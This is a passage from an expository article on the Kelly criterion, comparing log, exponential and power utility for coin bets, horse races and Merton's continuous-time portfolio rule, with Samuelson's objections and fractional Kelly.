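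Kelly's strategy isn't always the best way to reach a target by a deadline. A bettor who wants to double $100,000 within three tosses can't do it with Kelly's strategy, since three wins in a row lead only to $172,800. The best plan is to stake $50,000 on the first toss. After that, the bettor stakes the amount that would bring the total to $200,000 with a win, or everything if that isn't enough. This succeeds whenever at least two of the three tosses are heads, a chance of 64.8%. Breiman found the best plan for any number of tosses, and its stakes don't depend on p as long as p is above one half. He then proved that over many tosses the Kelly bettor's chance of reaching any target comes close to the best possible chance. It can still fall short of the best, and *A Comment on Geometric Mean Portfolios* corrected a published claim that Kelly's strategy maximises the probability of passing a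 given level of wealth in a fixed time.

In a contest over a single toss, a rival can usually beat the Kelly bettor. Someone who stakes 21% is ahead 60% of the time, though only by a little. Ferguson describes a game, analysed by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover in 1980, that removes this advantage. Each player starts with one dollar and may first exchange it for any fair gamble that can't go below zero. A player who swaps the dollar for an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 dollars, then stakes the Kelly fraction, can't be beaten more than half the time. With the random start, a tiny lead rarely decides who wins. The result requires both players to bet on the same toss. With separate tosses of a 75% coin, a rival who keeps the dollar and stakes all of it wins 9 times out of 16.

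### The exponential bettor's stake

A bettor with exponential utility chooses a number of dollars, x. Wealth after the toss is W + x or W − x, so expected utility is

−exp(−aW) × [p × exp(−ax) + (1 − p) × exp(ax)].

As with the fund, starting wealth affects only the factor in front. The best stake makes the sum in square brackets as small as possible. Its slope is zero when p × exp(−ax) = (1 − p) × exp(ax), so exp(2ax) = p/(1 − p) and

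x = (1/2a) × ln(p/(1 − p)).

With a = 0.00001 and p = 0.6, the odds p/(1 − p) are 1.5, their natural logarithm is 0.405, and the stake is about $20,300. This bettor values the toss as much as a certain gain of $2,041. A bettor with log utility and $100,000, staking $20,000, values it as much as a certain gain of $2,034.

With many tosses, the expected utility of final wealth is a product with one such bracket for each toss. The bettor can minimise each bracket separately, so the same dollar stake is best every time, provided the bettor can keep playing while in debt. The Kelly bettor doesn't need to plan ahead either. The logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term for each toss, and Ferguson shows that the best stake on a toss depends only on its own chance of winning. Even a bettor who knows that much better bets are coming has no reason to pass up a small edge today to save money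 for them.

### Small edges and large ones

For each dollar staked, the even-money bet has a mean return of m = 2p − 1 and a variance of σ² = 1 − m² = 4p(1 − p). The formulas for the fund would give a fraction of m/σ². The next table compares this fraction with the two exact answers, using a = 1/W for the exponential bettor so that relative risk aversion at current wealth is 1.

| Chance of heads | Kelly | Exponential | Mean over variance |
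|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.208 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 2.22 |

The three columns agree when the edge is small, because a small edge calls for a small stake. With a = 1/W, the two bettors are equally risk-averse at current wealth, so they make nearly the same choices over small gains and losses, as does anyone who uses only the mean and the variance. The Kelly fraction is exactly m, the exponential fraction is m + m³/3 plus higher-order terms, and mean over variance is m + m³ plus higher-order terms. The fractions therefore move apart as m grows. The cube is only 0.008 at m = 0.2 but reaches 0.512 at m = 0.8, where the higher-order terms also matter.

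With a 90% coin, the exponential bettor wants to stake $109,900, borrowing $9,900 and accepting a one-in-ten chance of ending up in debt. Exponential utility allows this because it is finite at zero wealth and below. The utility of having $100,000 is −0.37, compared with −1 for having nothing and −1.10 for owing $9,900. If borrowing is impossible, the bettor stakes the whole $100,000 on this coin, and on any other with p above about 88%. The mean-over-variance stake exceeds 100% of wealth at a lower p, about 81%, because that rule replaces the coin's payoff with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

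Log utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no gain can make up for even a tiny chance of losing everything. In the growth formula, the term ln(1 − f) likewise falls to minus infinity as f approaches 1. The Kelly bettor therefore always keeps some wealth back, even if the coin lands heads 99.9% of the time.

Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, give a formula that covers both small and large edges. It applies to any bet with two outcomes in which the bettor either wins b dollars per dollar staked or loses the whole stake. The Kelly fraction for such a bet is p − (1 − p)/b. Written in terms of the mean and variance, this becomes

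f = m/(m + σ²/(1 + m)).

For the 90% coin, the formula gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0.36/1.8) = 0.8, which is the correct fraction. The denominator is always greater than m, so the fraction stays below 1. As the edge shrinks toward zero with the variance fixed, the denominator approaches σ² and the formula approaches m/σ², the continuous-time Kelly fraction. As the edge grows without limit, the fraction approaches 1.

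The Kelly fraction can exceed 1 when an asset can't lose its whole value. Suppose the fund from the running example either gained 30% or lost 20% over a year, with equal probability, and the safe rate were zero. The mean would still be 5% and the standard deviation 25%. Growth is then greatest at f = 0.05/(0.3 × 0.2), or 83.3% of wealth. The exponential investor holds $81,100, and mean over variance gives 80%, as before. If the gains were larger, the Kelly investor might well borrow to buy more of the fund, but would never hold as much as five times their wealth, because they would then lose everything in a 20% fall.

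### Other odds and the horse race

The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), recalled a remark by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who defined a coward as someone who turns down a bet at two-to-one odds when allowed to choose the side. Samuelson corrected him: a coward is someone who won't make a sufficiently small bet of this kind. Both rules pass the test. On a fair coin that pays two to one, the Kelly bettor stakes 1/2 − (1/2)/2, or 25% of wealth. For general odds, the exponential stake is

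x = ln(pb/(1 − p))/(a(1 + b)),

which comes to $23,100 with a = 0.00001. Here the exponential bettor stakes less than the Kelly bettor with the same $100,000, whereas on the even-money coins the exponential bettor stakes more.

The reason is that the two bettors value large changes in wealth differently. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1 to both at $100,000. At $50,000 it is worth 2.00 to the log bettor and 1.65 to the exponential bettor, so the log bettor is more careful about large losses. At $150,000 it is worth 0.67 to the log bettor and 0.61 to the exponential bettor, so the log bettor values large gains more. On a coin with a strong edge at even money, the possible loss limits the stake. At longer odds, the bettor risks a little to win a lot, so the gain matters more.

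A horse race offers several bets at once, of which only one can win. Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model*, solved it for log, power and exponential utility. Horse i wins with probability pᵢ, and a winning ticket returns zᵢ dollars per dollar staked, including the stake. The bettor ranks the horses by expected payout, pᵢzᵢ, and backs the best ones, down to a cut-off. Let Q be the total probability of the horses the bettor doesn't back, divided by one minus the sum of 1/zᵢ over those the bettor does back. The cut-off is the point at which Q is smallest. If money held back earns no interest, the log bettor puts a fraction

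pᵢ − Q/zᵢ

of wealth on each chosen horse, and the exponential bettor puts

ln(pᵢzᵢ/Q)/(azᵢ)

dollars on it. Both bettors back the same horses. In one of Ferguson and Gilstein's examples there are four. The stakes below apply to a wealth of $100,000, with a = 0.00001 for the exponential bettor.

| Chance of winning | Payout per dollar | Expected payout | Log bettor's stake | Exponential bettor's stake |
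|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7 | $1.40 | $8,200 | $7,600 |
| 30% | $4 | $1.20 | $9,400 | $9,400 |
| 40% | $2 | $0.80 | nothing | nothing |
| 10% | $6 | $0.60 | nothing | nothing |

The bettors stake the same amount on the second horse and differ by $600 on the first, which has the longest odds. Neither backs the favourite, because its odds are too short for its chance of winning. Q is 0.824 here, which is also the fraction of wealth that the log bettor does not bet. A bettor with power utility and γ = 2 stakes about $4,000 and $4,700 on the two horses, roughly half as much as the log bettor, which matches the division by γ in Merton's rule.

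Betting on the coin is equivalent to betting on a race between two horses that each return $2. Putting these odds into Ferguson and Gilstein's exponential solution again gives a stake of [1/(2a)] × ln(p/(1 − p)).

The solutions differ sharply when the odds are so generous that backing every horse guarantees a profit. Suppose three horses have chances of 10%, 30% and 60% and payouts of $100, $10 and $1.50. The log bettor stakes everything and divides it 10%, 30% and 60%, matching the probabilities. The payouts don't affect this division, which Kelly had also noticed and found remarkable. If the payout on the first horse rose from $100 to $1,000, the log bettor would still stake 10% on it.

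The log bettor even puts 60% of the money on a horse that returns 90 cents per dollar on average. That bet is insurance, since it pays when the other two lose. The exponential bettor, who can borrow without limit in this model, has no best stake, because any combination of bets with a sure profit is always worth doubling.

### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson (1979), *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, grants that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but Samuelson denied that this was a reason for him to bet that way. Samuelson (2011), *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 article, argues that being virtually certain to end up richer doesn't make a strategy best for any finite number of bets, or even approximately best for a large number. Someone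 with power utility and a γ other than 1 gets lower expected utility from the Kelly fraction than from their own optimal fraction at every horizon.

Samuelson described a version of this in letters to the finance scholar William Ziemba, with three investors called Tom, Dick and Harriet (Ziemba 2016, *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*). In each period a share either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. Tom's utility is the square root of wealth, Dick's is the logarithm, and Harriet's is −1/W, which is power utility with γ = 2. The table shows how much each should put into the share, and the certainty equivalent of one period's investment for someone who starts with $100,000.

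| Investor | Best fraction | Value of own choice | Value of Dick's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 100% | $156,250 | $140,625 |
| Dick | 50% | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Harriet | 22% | $111,111 | $100,000 |

By her own measure, Harriet would be just as happy leaving all her money in cash as following Dick's strategy. Repetition widens the gap between the two strategies for her. Over ten periods, her own is worth $287,000 to her, while Dick's is still worth $100,000. Yet Dick will probably end up richer. On the same share, his chance of being ahead of her is 62% after ten periods and 96% after a hundred.

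Harriet turns down these odds because of the runs in which Dick does badly. If the share falls in eight periods out of ten, Dick is left with about $14,600 and Harriet with $64,600. The chance of eight or more falls is only 5%, but a utility of −1/W gives such outcomes a lot of weight. Longer horizons make them rarer but much more severe, so they matter however long the horizon is. Tom, by contrast, finds Dick too cautious. He cares more than Dick about the runs in which the share keeps quadrupling, and Dick's strategy gives up a large part of their value.

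Another part of Samuelson's argument covers exponential utility, which never rises above zero and is finite when wealth is zero. For utilities of this kind, Samuelson found that no fixed fraction can be optimal, although Kelly's may be the best of the fixed fractions. The optimal strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly's at low wealth and less at high wealth. A bettor who stakes $20,300 on every toss fits this pattern, since the stake is 41% of wealth at $50,000 and 10% at $200,000.

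### The replies from Kelly's defenders

Ziemba concedes nearly all of this. He writes that maximising the expected value of one utility function doesn't maximise that of a different one, and he doesn't think Kelly's supporters ever claimed otherwise. He also agrees that a long series of good bets can end badly, and shows this with a simulation. A bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake, at odds ranging from even money to five to one. The Kelly stake, as a fraction of wealth, is the expected profit per dollar staked divided by the odds, so it ranges from 14% at even money to 2.8% at five to one. In 1,000 runs, the median final wealth was about $17,000, and 166 runs ended with more than $100,000. But 130 runs ended with no more than the initial $1,000, and the worst ended with $18.

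Ziemba's defence is largely practical. He lists successful gamblers and fund managers who used the Kelly criterion, such as Edward Thorp, and others who invest as if they did, such as Warren Buffett, though he admits that the evidence for Buffett is circumstantial. A list of winners can't show how many people bet the same way and lost. It also doesn't address Samuelson's point, because Harriet never doubted that Dick would probably get rich.

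Ziemba is less convincing about Tom, whom he dismisses as someone who bets too much and "will eventually go bankrupt". Tom cares about the average square root of his wealth, and by that standard he is right to put everything into the share in the example. His strategy has a long-run growth rate of zero, since a quadrupling and a fall to a quarter cancel out, so anyone who cares about growth and safety should certainly avoid it. But calling it overbetting assumes that growth is what matters, which is the point in dispute.

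Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes at length, identified the source of the disagreement between Samuelson and Kelly's supporters. One portfolio can fairly be said to do better than another in the long run if, with probability one, there comes a time after which it stays ahead forever. This doesn't mean that an investor with a finite life should choose it. If an investor's utility depends on final wealth and stays the same as the horizon gets longer, Samuelson is right, and Kelly's strategy isn't even close to optimal. If utility depends instead on the growth rate achieved, Kelly's strategy is optimal in the limit. Breiman's theorems establish how wealth behaves in the long run, but not whether a person should value final wealth or growth, and Samuelson's argument doesn't show that valuing growth is wrong.

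Kelly wrote in 1956 that if the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke and having a fortune. Finkelstein and Whitley credit him with foreseeing that economists would mistakenly think his criterion assumed log utility.

Much the same disagreement has continued on internet forums. *Why Bet Kelly?*, a forum post, agrees with Samuelson that a person who accepts the axioms of expected utility should bet the Kelly fraction only if their utility is logarithmic. But it adds a reason why utility might look logarithmic even when the person's final goals aren't. Suppose someone wants money to save lives, and each dollar does equal good up to some limit and none beyond it. If many favourable bets still lie ahead, money today is valuable because it can be staked on them, and running out early is a disaster. Working backwards from the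 last bet gives a utility curve for today's wealth that drops steeply near zero and flattens out higher up. This curve only roughly matches a logarithm, so the best stake could be above or below the Kelly fraction.

*Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, another forum post, starts instead from repeated bets on a share that gains 50% or loses 40% with equal probability. The average return is 5%, but one gain and one loss together turn $100 into $90, so someone who keeps all their money in the share will almost certainly lose it over time. With only 10% of wealth in the share, the same two results turn $100 into $100.80. The writer doesn't know their own utility function but wants a policy they can repeat without risking ruin. For someone in that position, this is a sensible way to narrow the choice. It rules out very large stakes, but it doesn't single out the Kelly fraction, since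 any smaller fraction can also be bet repeatedly without ruin.

A long reply to that post points out that most arguments from repetition tacitly assume people should care about typical outcomes. Expected utility also counts the very unlikely ones. A bettor who values every dollar equally would choose the last column in the table of growth rates for the 60% coin and stake everything, however many times the bet was repeated. Another commenter answers that Kelly's strategy beats any other with probability one in the long run, so competition should favour traders who use it. That is a prediction about who will end up with the money, and it could be true even if every trader had Harriet's preferences.

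In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, the physicist Ole Peters tries to do without utility, arguing that Bernoulli, by choosing the logarithm, inadvertently replaced an average over possible outcomes with the growth rate that one person experiences over time. On this view, the logarithm comes from the way wealth multiplies, not from a person's tastes. The long reply objects that this only moves the choice elsewhere, because measuring success by the ratio of final to initial wealth, instead of by the difference, is already a way of taking the logarithm.

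Winnings also don't always compound. One commenter points out that many high-frequency traders exploit opportunities of limited size, so a trader with twice the capital can't place twice the bet. Their profits add up instead of compounding, and the Kelly fraction is no longer the best stake even for someone who wants the most money in the long run. The same is true for Kelly's gambler with an allowance of one dollar a week.

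## A portfolio rebalanced continuously: Merton's rule and its two special cases

The one-year investor trades once and the coin bettor chooses a stake before every toss, but Merton's investor trades continuously. Suppose a Kelly investor with $100,000 holds $80,000 of the fund, and the fund rises by 10%. The holding is then $88,000 and total wealth is $108,000. To bring the holding back to 80% of wealth, or $86,400, the investor sells $1,600. In Merton's model, each correction is tiny and costs nothing, and investors can borrow or sell short without limit. Nobody can trade like this, but the assumption greatly simplifies the mathematics. Only the mean and the variance matter, and one formula covers exponential, power and log utility.

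### Brownian motion and the wealth equation

Brownian motion is a model of random movement along a path that never jumps but is jagged at every scale. Its change over any stretch of time follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the length of the stretch, and changes over separate stretches are independent.

Merton lets Brownian motion drive the price of the risky asset. Over a short time h, measured in years, the asset returns

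(r + m)h + σ√h × Z,

where Z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A trading day is about 1/252 of a year, so the fund in the running example has a mean excess return of 0.02% a day and a standard deviation of 1.6%. It beats the safe asset on about 50.5% of days. Over such short periods, chance swamps the average.

This works even if individual returns don't follow a bell curve. *Kelly Criterion* (2020) divides a period into n independent bets, each with a mean return proportional to 1/n and a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. As n grows, the bettor's wealth behaves more and more like that of someone who bets continuously on a Brownian motion, whatever the distribution of a single bet. So a slightly biased coin, tossed thousands of times a year for small stakes, leads to the same problem as the fund.

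Over longer periods the returns compound, and the logarithm of the price is normally distributed instead of the price itself. The price therefore can't fall below zero, which removes the defect Elm Wealth found in the one-year model. For the same reason, Merton (1971), in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model*, considers this assumption much less objectionable than normally distributed price changes.

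The investor has wealth W, holds x dollars of the fund and spends money at a rate of C dollars a year. Over a short time h, wealth changes by

(rW + xm − C)h + xσ√h × Z.

If an investor has $100,000, holds $80,000 of it in the risky asset and spends $5,000 a year, then with a safe rate of 3% wealth grows by $2,000 a year on average. Over a single trading day, the average gain is $8 and the standard deviation is about $1,260.

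### The best holding at each instant

Let J(W) be the highest expected utility that the investor, with wealth W, can reach from now on by investing and spending. Merton finds the best plan by dynamic programming, which assumes that the investor will act optimally from the next instant onwards, so only the best x and C for the current instant remain to be chosen.

A gain or loss changes J according to its slope, J'(W), and its bend, J''(W). Over a short time h, holding x dollars of the fund changes J on average by

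[J'(W) × xm + ½J''(W) × x²σ²] × h.

The first term is the value of the expected gain, and the second is a deduction for risk, since J'' is negative for a risk-averse investor. A fuller calculation would add terms for the third and higher powers of the change in wealth, but these become negligible relative to the variance term as h shrinks. If the investor trades a hundred times as often, the variance term for each step falls to a hundredth, while a third-power term falls to a thousandth.

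At the best x, one more dollar adds as much to the first term as it takes away through the second, so J'(W) × m + J''(W) × xσ² = 0. Solving for x gives the general holding:

x = −J'(W)/J''(W) × m/σ².

The ratio −J''/J' is absolute risk aversion, measured on J instead of on the original utility function. The formula is therefore the one-year rule, m/(aσ²), with the investor's current risk aversion in place of a. With continuous trading, it is exact for any smooth, risk-averse utility function, while the one-year rule needed both exponential utility and normal returns to be exact.

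The same goes for the choice among several risky assets. Merton (1971) proves that if prices are log-normal, all investors can build their best portfolios from the same two funds, whatever their utility functions, wealth or time horizons. One fund can be the safe asset and the other the tangency portfolio. In the one-period model, investors with different kinds of utility held only approximately the same mix of risky assets.

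J depends only on wealth and the date because m, σ and r are constant. If they changed unpredictably, the general formula would have extra terms, since the investor would also want assets that do well when investment prospects get worse.

### Power utility and the constant fraction

To use the general formula, the investor needs to know J. With power utility, the scale of the problem reveals its shape. An investor whose wealth doubles can double their spending on every future date and keep all the fractions the same. This multiplies the utility of every outcome by 2^(1−γ), so J must be a constant times W^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The constant may depend on the date but not on wealth. It cancels from −J'/J'', which is W/γ, and the holding is

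x = Wm/(γσ²), or f = m/(γσ²).

With log utility, doubling wealth adds a fixed amount to J instead of multiplying it, and −J'/J'' equals W. This gives the Kelly fraction, m/σ².

The fraction doesn't depend on how much the investor spends or when the plan ends. Spending depends on the fund, except under log utility. For an investor with γ = 2 and no final date who discounts future utility at 5% a year, with a safe rate of 3%, Merton's formula gives spending of 4.5% of wealth a year. If the fund's excess mean rises from 5% to 6%, spending rises to about 4.7%. With log utility (γ = 1), spending is 5% in both cases. A better fund makes the investor richer, which is a reason to spend more now, but it also increases the reward for saving. The two effects cancel at γ = 1, and an investor with γ below 1 spends less when the fund improves.

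When a fund becomes riskier, the investor's best portfolio becomes less risky, a result that *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* calls surprising. If the fund's standard deviation doubles to 50% and its excess mean stays at 5%, the Kelly fraction falls from 80% to 20%, and the standard deviation of the whole portfolio falls from 20% to 10%. The investor could keep the portfolio's standard deviation at 20% by holding 40% in the fund, but the fund now offers less reward for each unit of risk, so it is best to take less risk.

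Merton (1971) shows that an investor with a guaranteed income should count its present value as part of their wealth. Suppose an investor with γ = 2 has $100,000 in savings and is certain to earn $20,000 a year for another 20 years. At a safe rate of 3%, those wages are worth about $301,000 today. The investor should put 40% of the combined $401,000, or about $160,000, into the fund, which means borrowing about $60,000. That is 160% of their savings, the same fraction an investor with γ = 0.5 and no wages should choose.

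### Exponential utility and the extra r

The exponential investor in Merton's 1969 paper has no final date and values spending at a rate of C dollars a year by −exp(−ηC)/η, where η (eta) is absolute risk aversion towards spending. In this case J is a negative constant times exp(−ηrW), so −J'/J'' is 1/(ηr) and the holding is

x = m/(ηrσ²).

This is a constant number of dollars, as in the one-year rule, but with an extra r in the denominator, which converts wealth into yearly spending. An investor who loses $1,000 and spreads the loss over all future years only has to cut spending by the lost interest, $30 a year at 3%. A dollar of wealth is therefore worth only r dollars a year of spending, so the investor's absolute risk aversion towards wealth is η times r.

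To match a = 0.00001 at a safe rate of 3%, η has to be about 0.00033, which gives a holding of $80,000. An investor who mistakenly put η into the one-year formula would buy only $2,400 of the fund. The extra r also makes the holding sensitive to interest rates. If the safe rate fell to 1% while η and the fund's excess mean stayed the same, the best holding would triple to $240,000, because a loss of $1,000 would cost only $10 a year.

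If this investor discounts the future at the safe rate, Merton's formula sets annual spending at rW + S²/(2ηr). With $100,000, that is $3,000 of interest plus $2,000. The $2,000 is also what the fund is worth each year to the one-year investor. It is half of the $4,000 that the fund earns on average above the safe rate, and the investor saves the other half.

An investor who cares only about wealth on a final date T needs a different version. A dollar gained today grows to exp(r(T − t)) dollars by then, so gains and losses today have a magnified effect on final wealth. With −exp(−aW) as the utility of final wealth, the general formula gives

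x = m × exp(−r(T − t))/(aσ²).

With a = 0.00001 and r = 3%, the investor holds about $43,900 of the fund when 20 years remain, $59,300 when 10 years remain and $80,000 at the end. With one year left, the holding is about $77,600, compared with $80,000 under the one-year rule. The two differ because gains made early in the year earn interest until the end, whereas the one-year investor receives the whole return on the last day.

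Merton (1971) shows that exponential and power utility belong to one family, called HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion). Holdings and spending are both straight-line functions of wealth if, and only if, the investor's utility is in this family. On a graph of the dollar holding against wealth, power utility gives a line through the origin and exponential utility gives a flat line. Other members of the family have both a slope and an intercept. Adding wages shifts the power investor's line upwards but does not change the exponential investor's holding, even in an example where the wage rises at random dates.

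### The growth curve

The Kelly fraction also follows from the growth rate, without any utility function. If $100 gains 10% and then loses 10%, $99 remains. The average return was zero, but the variation reduced wealth by 1% over two periods, or about 0.5% per period, half the variance of 0.01.

Thorp turns this into a derivation. An asset returns either m + σ or m − σ above the safe rate, with equal probability. Thorp divides the year into n independent steps, with returns of m/n plus or minus σ/√n, and calculates the expected logarithm of wealth. For a small return y, ln(1 + y) is close to y − y²/2, and as n grows the rest disappears. The growth rate for an investor who keeps a fraction f of wealth in the asset is

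g(f) = r + fm − f²σ²/2.

The continuous limit is a good approximation even when trading is infrequent. With 160% of wealth in the fund and a safe rate of zero, the formula gives a growth rate of zero. With one step a year the exact figure is 0.32%, and with monthly steps it is 0.03%.

In the next table the safe rate is 3% and the starting wealth is $100,000. The Kelly multiple is the fraction held divided by the Kelly fraction.

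| Kelly multiple | Fraction in the fund | Standard deviation | Growth above the safe rate | Median wealth after 20 years | Mean wealth after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | $182,000 | $182,000 |
| 1/2 | 40% | 10% | 1.5% | $246,000 | $272,000 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 2.0% | $272,000 | $406,000 |
| 3/2 | 120% | 30% | 1.5% | $246,000 | $605,000 |
| 2 | 160% | 40% | 0% | $182,000 | $903,000 |
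| 5/2 | 200% | 50% | −2.5% | $111,000 | $1.35 million |

The growth curve is an exact parabola with its peak at the Kelly fraction. An investor at twice Kelly has the same median wealth as someone who never buys the fund, but with a standard deviation of 40% a year. An investor at a Kelly multiple of k gets k(2 − k) times the maximum growth above the safe rate. An investor at half Kelly therefore gets three quarters of that growth with half the volatility of full Kelly.

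*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) shows that with several assets, the growth rate is again largest when the portfolio weights equal the inverse covariance matrix times the excess means. So if both funds from the earlier example are available, a Kelly investor with $100,000 holds the same amount of each as the exponential investor with a = 0.00001.

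For one asset, the growth lost by departing from Kelly is ½(S − fσ)², where S is the Sharpe ratio. Sharma (2026), in *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality*, connects this loss with information, as Kelly did with his gambler's wire. Someone who holds 40% of their wealth in the fund acts like a Kelly investor who believes its excess mean is 2.5%. The growth they lose, 0.5% a year, equals the rate at which returns build up evidence against that belief, measured in log odds. After a century, the expected total is only 0.5, or odds of about 1.6 to 1.

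Taxes and borrowing costs can change the Kelly fraction substantially. For the S&P 500 index of US shares, Thorp assumes an excess mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 15%, which give a Kelly fraction of 222%. If loans cost two percentage points more than Treasury bills pay, the fraction drops to 133%. A tax on gains that also refunds the same share of losses raises the fraction, because the government shares the risk. At a tax rate of 45%, the fraction rises by a factor of 1.82. Thorp warns against using that much leverage, because real investors can't adjust their holdings continuously.

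### One formula, two meanings

The growth rate looks familiar from the one-year problem. Dividing the exponential investor's certainty equivalent by starting wealth gives

1 + r + fm − aW × f²σ²/2.

At the one level of wealth where aW = 1, this equals one plus the Kelly growth rate. With $100,000 and a = 0.00001, the growth column in the table above therefore also gives the exponential investor's net gains as a percentage of wealth, so 1.5% means $1,500. Both investors maximize the same parabola, so they put the same fraction of their wealth at risk.

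But the penalty for variance means something different for each investor. Suppose both hold $80,000 of the fund for a year. For the exponential investor, who doesn't trade during the year, final wealth has a mean and median of $107,000, but the investor values it at $105,000. The $2,000 difference measures the investor's dislike of risk, not a loss of money. Someone with half the risk aversion would subtract only $1,000.

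For the Kelly investor, who rebalances throughout the year, final wealth has a mean of about $107,300 and a median of about $105,100. The gap comes from compounding, so anyone who kept 80% of their wealth in the fund would face it, whatever their attitude to risk. Thorp writes that the Kelly investor "appears to have" a utility equal to the mean minus half the variance. "Appears" is apt because an investor who only wants growth, with no separate dislike of variance, would choose the same portfolio.

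With power utility, both sources contribute. An investor with relative risk aversion γ who keeps a fraction f in the fund values the prospect as much as certain growth at a rate of

r + fm − γf²σ²/2.

Compounding accounts for f²σ²/2 of the penalty, and the investor's taste accounts for the remaining (γ − 1)f²σ²/2. The two parts are equal at γ = 2. With 40% in the fund, that investor expects 2% a year above the safe rate, loses 0.5% to compounding and subtracts another 0.5% for risk. Over 20 years, the investor values the prospect as much as a guaranteed $223,000, which is less than the median of $246,000. The second part is zero at γ = 1 and negative when γ is below 1, because the investor then cares more about the rare large fortunes that pull up the mean.

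*Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility* reaches the same trade-off, fm − γf²σ²/2, for an investor who trades only once. It uses John Campbell and Luis Viceira's approximation for log-normal returns, and the results differ only slightly from exact numerical solutions. So for an ordinary share fund, Merton's fraction is also a reasonable guide for people who rarely trade.

### Fractional Kelly

Many investors who accept Kelly's reasoning hold less of the risky asset than it recommends. They choose a Kelly multiple k below 1, most often a half, and keep a constant fraction kf of their wealth W in the asset, where f is the Kelly fraction. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, say the main disadvantage of the full Kelly rule is its very large wagers, which they attribute to its low absolute risk aversion of 1/W. Uncertainty about the mean is another common reason for choosing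 a smaller multiple.

By Thorp's formulas, an investor who holds the fund at the full Kelly fraction has to wait 100 years to be 84% sure of beating the safe asset, while one who holds it at half Kelly has to wait 44 years. To be 98% sure, each has to wait four times as long. The waits are long because the fund's Sharpe ratio is only 0.2, and they would be a quarter as long if it were 0.4. At any Sharpe ratio, the half-Kelly wait is less than half the full-Kelly wait, because halving the holding halves the volatility but gives up only a quarter of the growth.

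In continuous time, Merton's fraction is the Kelly fraction divided by γ, so a power-utility investor with γ = 1/k holds exactly k times the Kelly fraction. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) describes this as well known, and *Optimal Betting* (2025) states it as a theorem for every power utility function. Half Kelly corresponds to γ = 2 and quarter Kelly to γ = 4.

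The correspondence also works for multiples above 1. To an investor with γ = 0.5, holding 160% of wealth in the fund is worth as much as a guaranteed 4% a year above the safe rate, while holding the Kelly fraction is worth only 3%. At 160%, the investor's median wealth would grow no faster than at the safe rate, which most people would hate, but the preference is consistent. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) therefore goes too far in asserting that no rational investor would choose a multiple above 1 unless some constraint forced them to.

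An investor can also cut risk by applying the full Kelly fraction to only part of their wealth. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* looks for plans that an investor who wants high median wealth would not later want to abandon. Such a plan invests the Kelly fraction of whatever wealth exceeds a fixed floor. With $100,000 and a floor of $50,000, the investor starts with $40,000 in the fund, the same as at half Kelly. If wealth fell to $60,000, they would hold only $8,000 in the fund, compared with $24,000 at half Kelly. The floor protects against the worst losses but lowers median wealth. With a safe rate of zero, the median after 20 years is about $125,000 with the floor and $135,000 at half Kelly.

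### Fractional Kelly for discrete bets

For a coin toss the match with power utility is only approximate. Whelan (2026), in *The Kelly Criterion*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact stake for power utility. On an even-money bet with a chance p of winning, let A = (p/(1 − p))^(1/γ). The best fraction is

f = (A − 1)/(A + 1).

With γ = 1 this reduces to 2p − 1. The next table compares the stake for γ = 2 with half the Kelly stake, and its last column gives the γ at which half Kelly would be exactly right.

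| Chance of heads | Half Kelly | Best fraction, γ = 2 | γ that makes half Kelly exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 2.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 2.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 2.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.59 |

For a bettor with $100,000, the difference is $100 on the 60% coin and $10,000 on the 90% coin. The full Kelly stake on the 90% coin is 80% of wealth, and the danger of being left with very little keeps it from being larger. A bettor who stakes around half as much is further from that danger and can go somewhat above half Kelly.

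At long odds the error can go the other way. Suppose a bet pays ten to one and has a 20% chance of winning. Half Kelly is 6% of wealth, but the bettor with γ = 2 stakes only 5%, because large winnings add less to their utility than to a log bettor's.

No single γ fits every row of the table, and switching to another kind of utility doesn't help. Kadane (2011), in *Partial-Kelly Strategies and Expected Utility*, proved that no utility function makes a Kelly multiple below 1 exactly optimal for all bets, unless the function changes with the bet. Kadane also found that power utility with γ = 1/k is a good approximation to such a function, particularly when the bettor's edge is small. A bettor who always stakes half Kelly therefore only approximately maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function.

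Whelan is much harsher, and in lecture slides calls the idea that power utility justifies fractional Kelly an "urban legend" of online discussions. Whelan plots the best stake divided by the Kelly stake for various odds, beliefs and values of γ. The lines would all be flat if the claim were true, but none are. The underlying paper, *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?* (Whelan, 2023), concludes that dividing the Kelly stake by γ is generally a poor description of the best bet, although a footnote refers readers to work on fractional Kelly for assets that follow a Brownian motion.

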